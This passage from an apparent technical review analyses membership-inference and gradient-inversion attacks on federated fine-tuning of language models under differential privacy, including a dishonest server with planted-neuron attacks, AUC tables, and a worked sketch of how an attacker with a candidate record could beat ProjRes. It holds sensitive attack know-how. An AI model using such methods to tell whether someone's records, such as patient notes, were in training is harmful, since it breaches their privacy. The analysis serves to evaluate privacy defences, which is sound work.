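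Some of the results at ε = 0.1 exceed what the definition of differential privacy allows. The AUC should be at most 0.525 for a negligible δ, or about 0.55 if one record replaces another, but full fine-tuning averaged 0.75. Marek and colleagues chose the best result from several attack settings, which inflates scores. Some of their chunks may also come from the same document, and the guarantee for one chunk doesn't limit what the model reveals about a document that fills many chunks. The same problem would arise for a patient with many notes.

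These AUCs describe attacks on finished models. DP-SGD also protects the noisy gradients that a server sees, but the usual calculation of ε counts the random selection of records into batches as part of the protection. The guarantee is weaker against a server that tests whether a note was in one particular batch.

#### A dishonest server

Vu and colleagues also tested their planted-neuron attacks against differential privacy. They applied four randomisation methods to the data instead of adding Gaussian noise to gradients. Each ε covers a single round, and the AUCs in the table are averages over five language models.

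| Attack | ε = 10 | ε = 7.5 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer attack, whole text | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Two-layer attack, one token | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention attack | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

An attack that used the whole text withstood the noise better than one that used a single token. At ε = 5 the best attack was far from reliable, though the definition of differential privacy permits an AUC of up to 0.993. Vu and colleagues report the attacks' accuracy but not the models' task performance with this protection, so the results do not show whether the noise made the models worse at their tasks.

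None of these studies reports both the accuracy of a federated text classifier at a stated ε and the AUC of a gradient attack. A hospital would need both figures to decide whether the loss of accuracy is tolerable.

### An attacker who models the noise

ProjRes treats every direction in the gradient span alike, including those that are almost entirely noise, so a better attack is probably possible. Deng and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest adding a statistical model of the noise to the residual test.

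An attacker could improve the attack by discarding weak directions, as *DAGER* does to remove rounding error. In a 768 × 384 gradient, pure noise with standard deviation σ produces singular values of up to about 47σ, so any direction with a larger singular value probably comes from the batch. With σ = 0.01 the cutoff is about 0.47, and some of the batch's directions could exceed it. With σ = 0.1 the cutoff is 4.7, which is larger than the norm of a single clipped record's whole gradient.

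A server with a candidate record can do better because it knows which direction to examine. If it also has the record's label, it can compute the record's gradient, scale it to length 1 and take its inner product with the noisy gradient. The noise in this score has a standard deviation of σ regardless of the module's parameter count.

Suppose the batch contains one record, its gradient has length 1, and σ = 0.1. A member scores about 1, while a non-member scores about 0.5 if its gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the member's. The gap is five times the standard deviation of the noise, so the AUC would be almost 1, compared with the 0.582 that ProjRes achieved in the main experiment. With a cosine of 0.9, the gap would equal one standard deviation and the AUC would fall to about 0.76. The advantage would also shrink if the gradient were much shorter than 1. In a batch of 16, the other records'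 contributions would be unknown, and correlated gradients would again hide much of the difference between members and non-members.

An attacker cannot overcome the differential privacy limit with better modelling, but the limit weakens when a record is used repeatedly. With noise of 1 on the sum of the clipped gradients, the highest possible AUC is 0.76 for one batch. It rises to 0.89 if the attacker can combine three batches that contain the same record, and to 0.998 with 16 such batches. A client therefore has to choose its noise based on all of training, including every pass over its data.
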